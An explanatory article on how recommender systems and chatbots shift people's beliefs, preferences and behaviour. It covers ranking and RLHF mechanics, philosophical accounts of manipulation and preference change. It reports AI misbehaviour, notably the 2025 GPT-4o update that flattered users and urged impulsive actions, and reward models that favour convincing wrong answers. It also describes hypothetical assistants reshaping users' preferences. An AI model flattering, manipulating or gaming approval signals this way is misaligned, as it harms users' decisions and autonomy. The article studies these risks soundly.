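# Manipulation of Human Preferences and Beliefs by AI Systems

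## How AI systems come to influence what people believe, want and do

Recommender systems and chatbots are the two kinds of artificial intelligence that most people encounter in daily life. A recommender system chooses and ranks the posts, videos or products a person sees. A chatbot answers questions and holds conversations in ordinary language. A recommender system's feed can inform people or just make them angrier, and a chatbot can persuade them to correct a mistake or to make one. Research on manipulation by AI systems covers how this influence works, how large it is, and when it becomes manipulation, which roughly means influence that bypasses or impairs a person's ability to decide for themselves.

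Discussions of the risk often start from "narrow" AI, meaning a system that does one kind of job, such as a feed ranker that only scores posts. A narrow system can still reach many people and affect them strongly. Chatbots are not narrow, because they run on language models, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) says have become a general-purpose technology. But they raise the same questions, because their makers also train them on people's reactions. The two kinds of system have also begun to share designs. X (formerly Twitter) ranks its "For You" feed with a model whose design it adapted from the language model Grok-1.

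The risk is near-term because it doesn't require systems more capable than those already in use. OpenAI says ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February 2026 (DoNews, *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*). Meltwater's *Digital 2027 Report* (2026) counts 5.81 billion social media users and finds that one person in three uses generative AI. The same research puts the world average for time spent on social media and short video at 19 hours and 18 minutes a week (Güneş, *Dünya ortalamasını 7 saat aştık! Haftada 26 saat sosyal medyadayız*, 2026). Meta averages 3.64 billion daily users, though that total includes the messaging apps WhatsApp and Messenger as well as Facebook and Instagram (Veiga, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, 2026). These figures measure exposure, and it is harder to determine how much that exposure changes people.

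### Beliefs, preferences and behaviour

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes beliefs, which concern what the world is like, from preferences, which concern what a person would like it to be. Behaviour is what the person does, and is distinct from both.

A person's beliefs, preferences and behaviour can each change without the others. For example, suppose three office workers each drink a coffee every afternoon. The first reads that late caffeine spoils sleep and accepts it, but she likes coffee as much as ever and keeps drinking it, so only her belief has changed. The second gradually comes to prefer tea, but he keeps drinking coffee because the machine serves no tea. His preference has changed, while his opinions about caffeine have not. The third stops drinking coffee when the firm moves the machine two floors down. She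 would still enjoy the coffee and thinks no worse of it, so only her behaviour has changed.

In practice, influence on what people believe, want or do usually spreads to the other two. Franklin and colleagues stress that preferences and behaviour cause each other. People act on what they like, but they also often come to like something after doing it. The worker who no longer walks down to the machine may find after some months that she doesn't miss it. In the same way, a system whose makers want only to change what people click on may end up changing what those people want.

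Preferences are also hard to measure, because software records only behaviour and its designers have to infer what people want. Economists call a preference inferred from someone's choices "revealed" and one obtained by asking "stated". Both can mislead. For example, a man who wants tea but drinks coffee every day reveals a preference for coffee, while people who answer questions may misreport what they want or be swayed by the wording. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that nobody can work out from observation alone both what a person wants and how rationally the person pursues it, without some assumption about how people ought to choose. The same viewing record could come from someone who wants to watch videos until two in the morning or from someone who fails to stop.

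### How a recommender system ranks a feed

Social media companies keep many details of their systems private, but the basic procedure for recommending posts is well known. Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) describes it. The software first narrows the available posts to a few hundred, because scoring them all would take too long. For each remaining post, a model then estimates how likely the user is to engage with it, which means to click, like, reply, share or keep watching. The model bases this estimate on how similar users responded to similar posts.

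To train the model, engineers give it records of past users and posts, compare its guesses with what the users did, and adjust its internal numbers so that later guesses are more accurate. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, watching videos of 20 seconds on average and skipping half of them, leaves a record of more than half a million reactions.

The system then combines the estimates into one score per post, typically a weighted sum:

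score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

The weights that a ranking algorithm gives to different reactions strongly affect which posts it promotes. NYU CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* reports that in code Twitter published in 2023, a like counted for half a retweet and a reply for 27 retweets. If a retweet is worth 1 and other reactions are ignored, a pleasant holiday photograph that a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking and a 0.1 per cent chance of replying to scores 0.05 + 0.027, or about 0.08. A provocative opinion with a 2 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.01 + 0.27, or 0.28, and ranks well above the photograph. A company that values replies this highly can therefore promote provocative posts even if nobody there favours provocation.

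A last step adjusts the order, for example to keep one prolific account from filling the screen. *Recommended Selves* (2026) points out that even this variety usually serves engagement over the longer run. X has since removed hand-made rules about content from its system, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, but its model still predicts reactions, and the final score is a weighted combination of those predictions.

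A company presumably cares about revenue and about whether users come back next year. According to Narayanan, platforms optimise for engagement instead because those larger goals give no guidance about which post to show at a given moment, whereas every post produces an immediate reaction or the lack of one. Engagement is therefore a measurable proxy for those goals, and it can diverge from them. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them. Misleading and sexualised thumbnails spread, and the company switched to expected viewing time. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes a more general bias: clicks and views over-represent quick emotional reactions, so a system that learns from them learns less about what people would want on reflection.

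None of this requires much insight into any one person. In 2023 users engaged with fewer than 1 per cent of recommended posts on most platforms, and with slightly over 5 per cent on TikTok. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay concludes that these systems predict individuals poorly but crowds rather well, and that their power, and sometimes their danger, comes from predicting crowds.

### How developers train a chatbot

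A chatbot begins as a language model trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Developers call this stage pretraining. The resulting model contains a great deal of information but answers questions badly. Lambert gave the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base. It supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, gambling legislation and the calendar, as a web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a version with further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

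Two kinds of further training make most of that difference. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on examples of questions with good answers, which teaches it the form of a reply. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then teaches it which replies people like better. Raters see two answers to the same question and choose one. Since human ratings are costly, slow and inconsistent, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, developers use the choices to train a second model, the reward model, which can stand in for the raters. It gives each answer a number, r. In the usual formula, the gap between two numbers determines how likely a person is to prefer answer A to answer B:

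probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answers A and B get equal scores, the reward model predicts that raters are equally likely to choose either. If A scores 1 point higher, it predicts that they will choose A about 73 per cent of the time, and if A scores 2 points higher, about 88 per cent. Developers adjust the reward model to fit the raters' actual choices as closely as they can. The chatbot then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the chatbot more likely to write the kinds of answer that score highly.

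The score measures raters' approval, so if they choose a wrong answer because it sounds convincing, the reward model learns to score it highly and the chatbot learns to produce more like it. For this reason, Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", much as engagement is for a feed. RLHF is now only one part of a longer training process. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where flattering the rater gains nothing. But how to console someone, or how firmly to contradict them about politics, has no checkable answer, so developers still rely on judgements of what a good reply looks like.

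### Three routes to influence

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) distinguishes several ways in which an AI system can come to manipulate people. In the most familiar, a person intends the manipulation and uses the system as a tool. For example, the operator of a disinformation campaign asks a language model for hundreds of posts in different voices, or a seller uses personal data to find the moment when a customer is easiest to sway.

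AI models can learn to manipulate people by imitation. The text that developers use for pretraining includes novels and web pages in which people flatter, threaten and mislead one another. A model that learns to continue this text also learns those techniques, and the right prompt can lead it to use them. Filtering out this material is difficult because manipulation is often subtle. A guilt-inducing letter, for example, may contain no false statements or offensive words. Learning by imitation is mainly a concern for language models, because feed rankers don't write text, though they can show a manipulative post to many readers.

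The remaining route is the training target. When a system is rewarded for human reactions, training can reinforce anything that produces those reactions, including manipulation. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that steers people into a long video series, which they keep watching because they have already put in so many hours, not because they are interested. They also mention that chatbots may win raters' approval for wrong answers by using an authoritative tone. The fact that such behaviour would be rewarded doesn't prove that a given system has learned it, and formal work on incentives examines this distinction closely.

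OpenAI has described a case of this kind in ChatGPT. In late April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It offers this as an early assessment, so how much the ratings contributed remains uncertain. Still, the mechanism is the one Carroll and colleagues had described two years before.

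The routes can also combine. Narayanan discusses online advertisements that show earwax or toenail fungus. Advertising systems favour whatever draws clicks, and clicks are so rare that a disgusting picture succeeds if one viewer in a thousand is curious enough to click. Advertisers noticed this and supplied more such pictures. This process uncovered a weakness in human attention, even though the system had no concept of disgust and the advertisers hadn't designed the system.

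Distinguishing these routes matters because they need different remedies. Closing a propaganda outfit's accounts does not fix a reward signal that favours flattery, and a determined propagandist can still get persuasive lies from a model trained with better reward signals.

### How to read an experiment

If heavy users of a political feed hold more extreme views than light users, the feed may have changed their views, or people with extreme views may like the feed more. Researchers can distinguish these explanations with a randomised experiment. They randomly assign people either to receive a treatment, such as a conversation with a persuasive chatbot, or to a control group that does not. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so any later difference larger than chance would produce comes from the treatment.

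The effect a study measures depends on what its control group does. If the control group talks to the same chatbot about gardening, the comparison isolates the effect of the persuasive content. If it reads a leaflet, the comparison shows whether the chatbot works better than older methods. In studies of social media feeds, the control group might see posts in chronological order or use no social media at all, and these can give quite different results.

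Researchers report effects on yes-or-no outcomes in percentage points. If 10 per cent of the control group and 12 per cent of the treated group sign a petition, the effect is two percentage points. A journalist could also correctly call it a 20 per cent increase, which sounds much larger.

Effects on attitudes measured on a scale are commonly reported in standard deviations (SD). The SD measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If people rate a policy from 0 to 100 with an SD of 25 points, and the control group averages 50 and the treated group 55, the effect is 5 divided by 25, or 0.2 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average treated person then rates the policy higher than about 58 per cent of the control group does (50 per cent would mean no effect). With an effect of 0.5 SD, the figure would be 69 per cent. On a yes-or-no question where opinion divides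 about evenly, five percentage points equal about 0.1 SD.

Every estimate is uncertain. An estimated effect of 0.05 SD with a 95 per cent interval from −0.02 to 0.12 is compatible with no effect, and also with an effect more than twice as large as the estimate. Averages also don't show how much effects vary between people. A mean shift of 0.1 SD might come from everyone moving slightly or from a few people moving a long way, and the second may do more harm.

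An experiment also shows effects only on the outcomes it measures. Companies constantly run randomised experiments, called A/B tests, and OpenAI ran one before the April 2025 update. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The test tracked ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, but none of these showed in enough detail how sycophantic the model had become.

Small effects can matter at the scale of these products. A shift of one percentage point among 1.2 billion weekly users would be 12 million people. But this estimate assumes that the effect in the experiment also holds for people who use the chatbot for their own purposes, without being paid.

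## Where acceptable influence ends and manipulation begins

An experiment can show that a chatbot changed people's minds, but not whether it did so acceptably. That judgement depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers haven't settled on a definition. They agree more about rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion means offering someone reasons to evaluate. Coercion means leaving someone no reasonable option but to comply, as a robber with a gun does. Most philosophers place manipulation somewhere between the two, but a good deal of harmless influence falls there as well. For example, a candidate who dresses smartly for an interview neither argues nor threatens, and few people would accuse her of manipulation.

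The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on the risks of general-purpose AI, describes manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Because the line between manipulation and acceptable influence is hard to draw, the report also covers persuasion that some people would consider neutral or beneficial.

### Five test cases

Carroll and colleagues mention five cases that make the rival definitions easier to compare:

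- A maths tutoring program chooses the order of exercises so that students learn more. Its whole purpose is to change what they believe.
- A country registers everyone as an organ donor unless they opt out. Registrations are much higher than under an opt-in rule, because people tend to leave a default alone. (Carroll and colleagues accidentally swap the two terms.)
- A cigarette packet carries a frightening picture of disease. Smokers who see it learn nothing new.
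- A man who doesn't want his friend to board a plane tells her about recent crashes. Everything he tells her is true.
- A user asks a recommender system to steer him towards learning more mathematics.

The tutor, the cigarette warning and the requested steering look acceptable, and the talk of crashes looks manipulative. The donor default is disputed. It is a "nudge", a change in how a choice is presented that is meant to affect what people choose. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein poses a similar puzzle in *Manipulation* (2025) with eight cases, including graphic cigarette warnings and a city that makes clean energy the default. A good definition of manipulation should match the easy judgements or justify revising them.

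### The main accounts

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Robert Noggle, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) explains why it is hard to define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, the definition many people think of first. Subliminal advertising would clearly fit, if it worked as films portray it. But if "bypass" means that the target does no reasoning at all, guilt trips and flattery don't count as manipulation, since their victims still deliberate. Broadening it to any non-rational influence would include a cigarette warning that appeals to emotion, or asking a child how she would feel if someone took her toys. One could reply that some appeals to emotion are rational, but deciding which ones are is the original problem.

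Another version drops the idea of a bypass. The philosopher Massimo Renzo, whose 2025 work the entry discusses, argues that manipulators exploit their target's reasoning to stop the target from responding properly to the reasons that apply. This fits the talk of crashes well, because the friend may reason sensibly from the stories she hears, but the man has chosen them to mislead her. Renzo's account still needs to specify which reasons matter, since what is good for a person, what is moral and what makes sense given her beliefs can differ.

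Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, in which the manipulator intentionally and covertly affects someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is hidden if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware. This distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are usually open. It also explains why online services cause particular concern, because they collect data that reveal people's weaknesses and can adjust what each person sees accordingly.

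On this account the maths tutor does not manipulate students, even if they have no idea why one exercise follows another, because it exploits no weakness. Susser and colleagues do not consider nutrition labels manipulative either, but they call it "plausibly manipulative" to put healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria. The donor default is probably in the same category as the cafeteria placement, because it also relies on a bias that people may not notice. Susser and colleagues add that a manipulative nudge may still be justified.

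One objection to the view that manipulation must be hidden is that some manipulation is open. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows the case of Janice, whose father repeatedly tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She sees what he is doing, but feels guilty and cancels the trip. Klenk also imagines Zaire, a marketing expert who notices advertisements for baby products as she approaches 30. She knows exactly how and why they reach her, but she starts to doubt her decision not to plan for children.

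Susser and colleagues suspect that most such cases are failed attempts at concealment, and hold that, strictly speaking, manipulation succeeds only when the target is unaware of it. That doesn't account for Zaire, who isn't protected by what she knows. Klenk also objects that if discovery ends manipulation, whether a salesman manipulates a customer depends partly on how alert the customer is. Governments might then find it easier to tell the public to be vigilant than to restrain the salesman.

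Trickery accounts instead define manipulation by the state of mind that the manipulator tries to produce. In Noggle's 1996 version, manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Deception is the special case that involves beliefs. This account best explains what is wrong with the talk of crashes, which contains no falsehood but produces more fear than the danger warrants. It also explains why the cigarette warning seems acceptable, since smoking is dangerous enough to warrant the fear.

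Philosophers who favour this approach disagree about whose standards count. Suppose the man sincerely believes that flying is deadly. Judged by his own standards, he is helping his friend see the danger and so isn't manipulating her, but he is manipulating her if the standard is objective.

Trickery accounts have more trouble explaining nagging and peer pressure, which needn't give anyone a false belief or a misplaced emotion. Pressure accounts cover both, because they count pressure as manipulation when it penalizes refusal but falls short of coercion. The medical ethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a patient who takes a drug he isn't convinced he needs because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. Most writers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one kind of manipulation. It can't be the only kind, because the talk of crashes involves no pressure.

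Defining manipulation as "trickery or pressure" doesn't explain what the two have in common. Noggle argues in a 2025 book that both work by inducing mistakes. Trickery makes a person think or feel something mistaken, while pressure leads them to act against their own better judgement. Another philosopher, Shlomo Cohen, doubts that pressure works this way. His doubt seems reasonable, because a patient whose doctor pressures him to take a pill might correctly judge that keeping the doctor's goodwill is worth taking it.

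### Manipulation through carelessness

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, raises a different objection to trickery accounts. Some website software automatically tests several designs and keeps the one that sells most. That design may be a "roach motel", a subscription that is easy to start and exhausting to cancel. No one tried to trick the customers, because the owner wanted only an effective page and the software has no intentions in the ordinary sense.

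Klenk therefore defines manipulation as aiming to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, without caring whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there are for doing so. A manipulator may still take great care to choose a method that works.

On one account, manipulation requires no intent to harm or deceive. This account builds on the philosopher Marcia Baron's suggestion that manipulators may simply want their way and be reckless about how they get it. It can also apply to machines if we consider what a feature is for. A "watch next" button is manipulative if its function is to keep people watching and does not include giving them reasons to watch.

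The definition is very broad. Klenk accepts that it covers parents who distract a toddler instead of explaining, and officials who choose a default because it works. He treats "manipulative" as a neutral description and suspects that such influence is often permissible. Sunstein similarly prefers to define manipulation before judging it, because a doctor who manipulates a patient into avoiding a serious health risk may be doing the right thing. But a definition this broad may also cover almost every output of a language model. Klenk acknowledges this danger and says that such a result would be unhelpful because it would blur the boundary between legitimate and illegitimate uses.

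The table applies each account to the five cases. "Yes" means that the case counts as manipulation.

| Case | Bypassing reason (broad version) | Hidden exploitation of weaknesses | Trickery | Pressure | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths tutor | No | No | No | No | Only if its method ignores whether students see why an answer is right |
| Donor default | Yes | Probably | No | No | Yes |
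| Cigarette warning | Yes | No | No, if the fear suits the danger | No | Yes, if officials chose it only because it works |
| True talk of crashes | No, if the friend weighs the facts | Only if he hides what he is doing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Requested steering | Yes, if it works through habit | No, if the user understands it | No | No | Yes, if it works through habit |

The broad version of the bypassing-reason account does worst. It classifies the cigarette warning as manipulation, and may do the same with the steering the user asked for, but it can exclude the talk of crashes. The pressure account also excludes the talk of crashes, as does the hidden-influence account if the man is open about his purpose and his choice of stories. The carelessness account includes it, but may also include the warning and the requested steering, and then a separate moral judgement is needed to excuse them.

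The trickery account matches all four easy judgements, but only because a person is telling the crash stories. Suppose instead that a recommender system shows nervous flyers more stories about crashes because they keep reading them. The effect on the reader may be the same, but Noggle's 1996 definition no longer applies because no one intends to frighten her, while Klenk's does.

### Four axes for judging an AI system

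Carroll and colleagues identify four elements that recur in definitions of manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. For each, they consider how one might measure it in an AI system and what goes wrong if a definition includes it or leaves it out.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would earn it more reward in training. Researchers can look for such incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from the system's decisions, through the things they affect, to its reward. If a path leads from a recommender system's choice of posts through the user's mood to later clicks, the system has an incentive to affect that mood. These diagrams are difficult to draw, partly because a person's beliefs and preferences are hard to divide into separate variables. Examining the reward formula alone isn't enough to rule out manipulation, because a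 language model can also learn to manipulate from its training text.

A definition of manipulation that required an incentive to influence people would exclude a system that manipulated them by chance, whatever the effect on them. But such an incentive isn't sufficient for manipulation either, because the system may never learn to act on it. Even a system that does act on it may not be manipulative. An AI maths tutor, for example, has an incentive to change students' beliefs because its designers want it to teach them.

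Covertness is the extent to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Researchers could ask users about this, but users may be wrong about how the system works, and the question may prompt them to agree that it changed them. Researchers could also measure covertness indirectly by testing how well people understand the system, for example whether they can predict what it will do. It is also unclear what people need to know for influence not to be covert. A user who asks a recommender system to steer him towards mathematics knows the aim, but he may not know which recommendations serve it.

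Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably has to be covert. They classify influence that a person knows about as persuasion if the person meaningfully accepts it and as coercion if not. Zaire is hard to place in this scheme. She knows about the advertisements and doesn't welcome them, but they leave all her options open, so it would be odd to call them coercive. But a definition that doesn't require covertness needs another way to separate manipulation from persuasion, such as Klenk's question about reasons.

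Harm is the hardest element to measure. On one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. Because people change anyway, researchers have to estimate how she would have changed without the system, which could mean with a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no feed. They also have to decide which changes are bad, since a news feed that informs her also changes her. This is harder when the system has changed the preferences she would use to judge them.

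If a definition of manipulation requires harm, beneficial nudges never count as manipulation, and anyone applying the definition must decide whether, for example, a shift to the political left is harmful. Some researchers avoid this by treating all intentional influence by an AI system as manipulation. But that definition would count an AI maths tutor as manipulative, even though a tutor has to influence students to be useful.

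Observers may also mistakenly infer manipulation from choices they dislike. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry cites Sarah Skwire's criticism of the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, who described various sales practices as manipulative. Skwire accused them of contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves. Whether or not her accusation is fair, a bad choice is weak evidence that someone manipulated the chooser.

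### Tests of machine intent

The remaining axis, intent, helps to exclude accidents. During training, a system may try random actions to find out which are rewarded. If one of these happens to be covert and harmful, and the objective rewards it, a definition without intent counts it as manipulation even if the system doesn't do it consistently. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about machine consciousness, and they stress that designers remain responsible whether or not the system has intent.

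There are several possible tests of whether an AI system intended something. Roughly stated, Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner's test has three conditions: the system performed the action, it could have done something else, and by its own model and goals no alternative was better. A feed that shows crash stories to nervous flyers could easily pass. It showed the stories when it could have shown others, and its model predicted that no other choice would earn more clicks. But in this rough form, the test covers the act of showing the stories and doesn't settle which of their effects the feed intended.

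Under Henry Ashton's basic test, which draws on criminal law, a system intends a result only if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. The feed may therefore intend the extra reading. It probably doesn't intend the reader to cancel her flight, because it neither observes nor predicts what happens at the airport. Yet the cancelled flight may be the more serious consequence.

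Both tests require knowing what the system expects and what it is trying to achieve. In a language model this information is implicit and hard to extract, though Carroll and colleagues think research into models' internal workings is a promising way to find it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues look at behaviour instead, roughly defining an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. Researchers could therefore give the feed simulated readers who find crashes boring, let it adapt, and see whether it switches to another topic that keeps them reading. If it reliably does, planning becomes a more plausible explanation than accident.

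Klenk suggests a test that does not depend on intent. It compares what the system showed a user with what it would have shown if its aim had been to reveal reasons to that user. For a nervous flyer, the alternative might include accident rates and a comparison with driving. A large difference would suggest that the system is indifferent to reasons. This test is easier to apply to a machine than a test of intent, but someone still has to decide what a reason-revealing answer looks like, which is simple for air safety and much harder for abortion or immigration.

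The Stanford Encyclopedia entry lists other ways to deal with algorithms that lack human intentions. One could deny that they manipulate, say that they do so only in a looser sense, or blame designers who took too little care to prevent manipulation. The last option may be the most useful in practice, because designers can be held accountable for what they built.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

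Influence can be objectionable because of how it works or what it leads to. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) calls these process harm and outcome harm. It defines a manipulative output as one that is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information, and that is likely to make the person's decision-making worse or less their own. A rationally persuasive output is also likely to change these, but through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.

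The definition is based on an output's likely effects, so applying it requires no view about machine intent. Its final condition also helps classify the cigarette warning, which plays on fear but may improve the decision.

Either harm can occur without the other. Someone might use sound evidence to persuade a babysitter to give a child a nutritious meal, unaware that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. The persuasion is rational, but the outcome is harmful. Conversely, a fitness coach might get a client to do exercise that is good for her by shaming her about her body. El-Sayed and colleagues use the coach to show how mixed real influence is, since the same coach may also cite good research on the benefits of exercise. Both harms occur in their worst example, in which a chatbot convinces a person that they have no friends and the person self-harms.

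Treating the process as a harm in itself lets developers check a model for manipulative techniques before release, when nobody has yet suffered any consequences. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses the frequency of such techniques as a proxy for process harm, and changes in people's beliefs and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. It finds that the first doesn't consistently predict the second. Neither measure is exact, and people may change their minds because of a model's honest arguments as well as its manipulative techniques.

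Not everyone accepts that manipulation is always harmful. It is usually said to undermine autonomy, a person's capacity to govern their own life. Michael Klenk and Jeff Hancock reply in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so researchers need evidence to show a loss of autonomy. Manipulation even seems to protect autonomy in some cases, such as when a woman decides to leave an abusive partner, is later tempted to return, and is manipulated by a friend into keeping to her decision. A common view is that the manipulation counts morally against the friend's act, since an honest conversation would have been better if it had worked, but that the act was justified overall. The philosopher Sophie Gibert goes further and argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself, and that when it is wrong, this is because it infringes some other right.

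### Rules without a full definition

Perhaps nobody needs to settle all this before acting. Gibert holds that one can answer the important moral questions about manipulation without defining it. Anne Barnhill, another philosopher, recommends identifying the feature that prompts the complaint and asking whether it is objectionable. Sunstein doubts that a single definition will cover all manipulation, and offers two in his book. He also proposes a legal right against some forms of manipulation, and thinks an approximate definition is enough for it.

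Cohen argues in his 2025 book that manipulation has no sharp boundary. He describes it as a cluster of features that come in degrees, such as exploiting psychological weaknesses, lacking transparency and having unwanted effects, and says no set of them is both necessary and sufficient. He also counts much everyday tact as manipulation, and concludes that manipulation isn't even typically bad. Lawmakers who accept that the boundary is vague would still have to choose a cut-off and defend it on practical grounds.

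Working without a single definition causes problems. Klenk observes that different kinds of manipulation need different remedies. A disclosure notice may help against hidden influence, but it does nothing for a customer who knows they are stuck in a roach motel, a service that is easy to join and hard to leave. Adopting a broad definition for the sake of safety also causes problems. Kenton and colleagues recognised that the broad definition they proposed in 2021 could apply to a harmless story that plays on the emotions. A filter that looks for manipulative wording is also unlikely to work well, because a sentence like "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or an ordinary reminder, depending on who says it and why.

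Barnhill's approach works best where the objectionable feature is easy to observe. A regulator can require companies to make cancelling as easy as subscribing, or to disclose who paid for a chatbot's recommendation, without deciding what manipulation is. The approach helps less with the feed that shows crash stories to nervous flyers. Every story is true and the feed hides no sponsor or fee, so a rule would have to address how the feed selects stories. Someone would then have to decide how much crash news is too much.

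## Whose preferences count when the system changes them

Letting readers decide how much crash news is too much works when their wants don't change. A grocer who stocks the tea his customers like serves them better than one who doesn't. But a feed or a chatbot can satisfy users either by supplying what they already want or by leading them to want what it supplies, and satisfied users look the same in both cases. A nervous flyer who keeps opening crash stories may have wanted them all along, or the feed may have led her to want them.

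*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formally treats the problem of preferences that an AI system can change. It begins with Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. Suppose developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries satisfied her more than urging her to eat well. The assistant would soothe her, and she would eat fast food without guilt and be truly satisfied. But the Alice who made the first request might be horrified. Whether the assistant gave Alice what she wanted depends on whether her earlier or later preferences count.

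Suppose a woman rates her present life 6 out of 10 and the life an AI system could lead her into 2. If the system changed her preferences, she would rate the new life 8. By her present ratings, the system should leave her alone, since 6 is higher than 2. But if each life is judged by the self who would live it, the system should change her, since the new life gets an 8 and her present life a 6.

A cautious designer might allow only changes that the user's present self rates at least as highly as staying the same. This rule protects her from the life she rates at 2. But suppose she could also learn to love opera. She now rates that life at 5, less than her current life, because the evenings sound long and expensive, but she would rate it at 9 once she had learned. The rule would block this change too, along with anything else that people come to love against their own expectations.

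### Change compared with what?

The simplest baseline is the preferences a person had when they first used the system, but serving those can keep the person from changing. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in" and give the example of a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences at the outset and then keeps serving those. If the user endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at that point, the chatbot will encourage those patterns, even if the user would soon have begun to question them. Updating the chatbot from time to time may not help, because a user it has kept from changing may ask it to carry on as before.

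Because people's preferences change anyway, another baseline uses the "natural shift", the path those preferences would have followed without the system, and counts only departures from it as the system's influence. But that path may be a bad one, and part of the job of tutors and therapists is to change it. Kanwal and Tran (2026) concede in *Constructive Alignment* that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where people's existing paths reflect addiction, discrimination or violence.

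One of the researchers who proposed this baseline defends it in a comment on Nora Ammann's essay *Risks from causing illegitimate value change*. The researcher grants that the baseline might rule out some beneficial changes, but argues that the system's effects can't be arbitrarily bad, because it won't drive anyone into a state they would have judged bad by the preferences they would otherwise have had.

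That protection is weaker than it sounds. Carroll and colleagues show this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. Left alone, he never tries, so his natural preferences continue to favour poetry. An assistant that served those preferences would push him into becoming a poet, and he would then hate it. The outcome would satisfy only preferences he no longer has.

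Researchers can't observe what a user would have preferred without the system, so they need a proxy. Carroll and others earlier used a random selection of recommendations. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, call the reasoning promising but the execution lacking. A random feed isn't neutral, because it also changes people by showing them things they would never have looked for. A chronological feed has the advantage of existing as a product, but it favours whoever posts most often and depends on the accounts a user follows, some of which a recommender may have suggested.

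The choice of baseline can be arbitrary even in a toy example. In a case about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues had to define "doing nothing" for a recommender that must show something. They chose the news that a site ranking by upvotes would show, and called this choice somewhat arbitrary. Kanwal and Tran let the baseline vary with the context, so an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. This is sensible, but the verdict then depends largely on which comparison is chosen. For example, a chatbot that makes pupils more ambitious looks intrusive compared with no tutor but unremarkable compared with a good one.

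### Preferences about preferences

Ashton and Franklin's own remedy is to ask about people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, may enjoy a film but wish he didn't. One of the authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out. He would welcome a recommender that got him to like them, even though it would change his preferences.

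This helps with the opera case. The woman may rate an opera-loving life at 5 and still wish she loved opera. She presumably has no such wish about the life she rates at 2. Franklin and colleagues add that people have preferences about how their preferences change. She might be glad to develop a taste for opera by going to performances but appalled to get it from subliminal messages.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could warn users how an item is likely to change them and ask for consent, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. The system would need to be able to predict those changes. They note that it could also get around this safeguard by first changing the user's meta-preferences and then respecting them. They argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary wants, since a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but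 not their wish to be healthy. Alice's assistant, however, influences the wish to be healthy itself.

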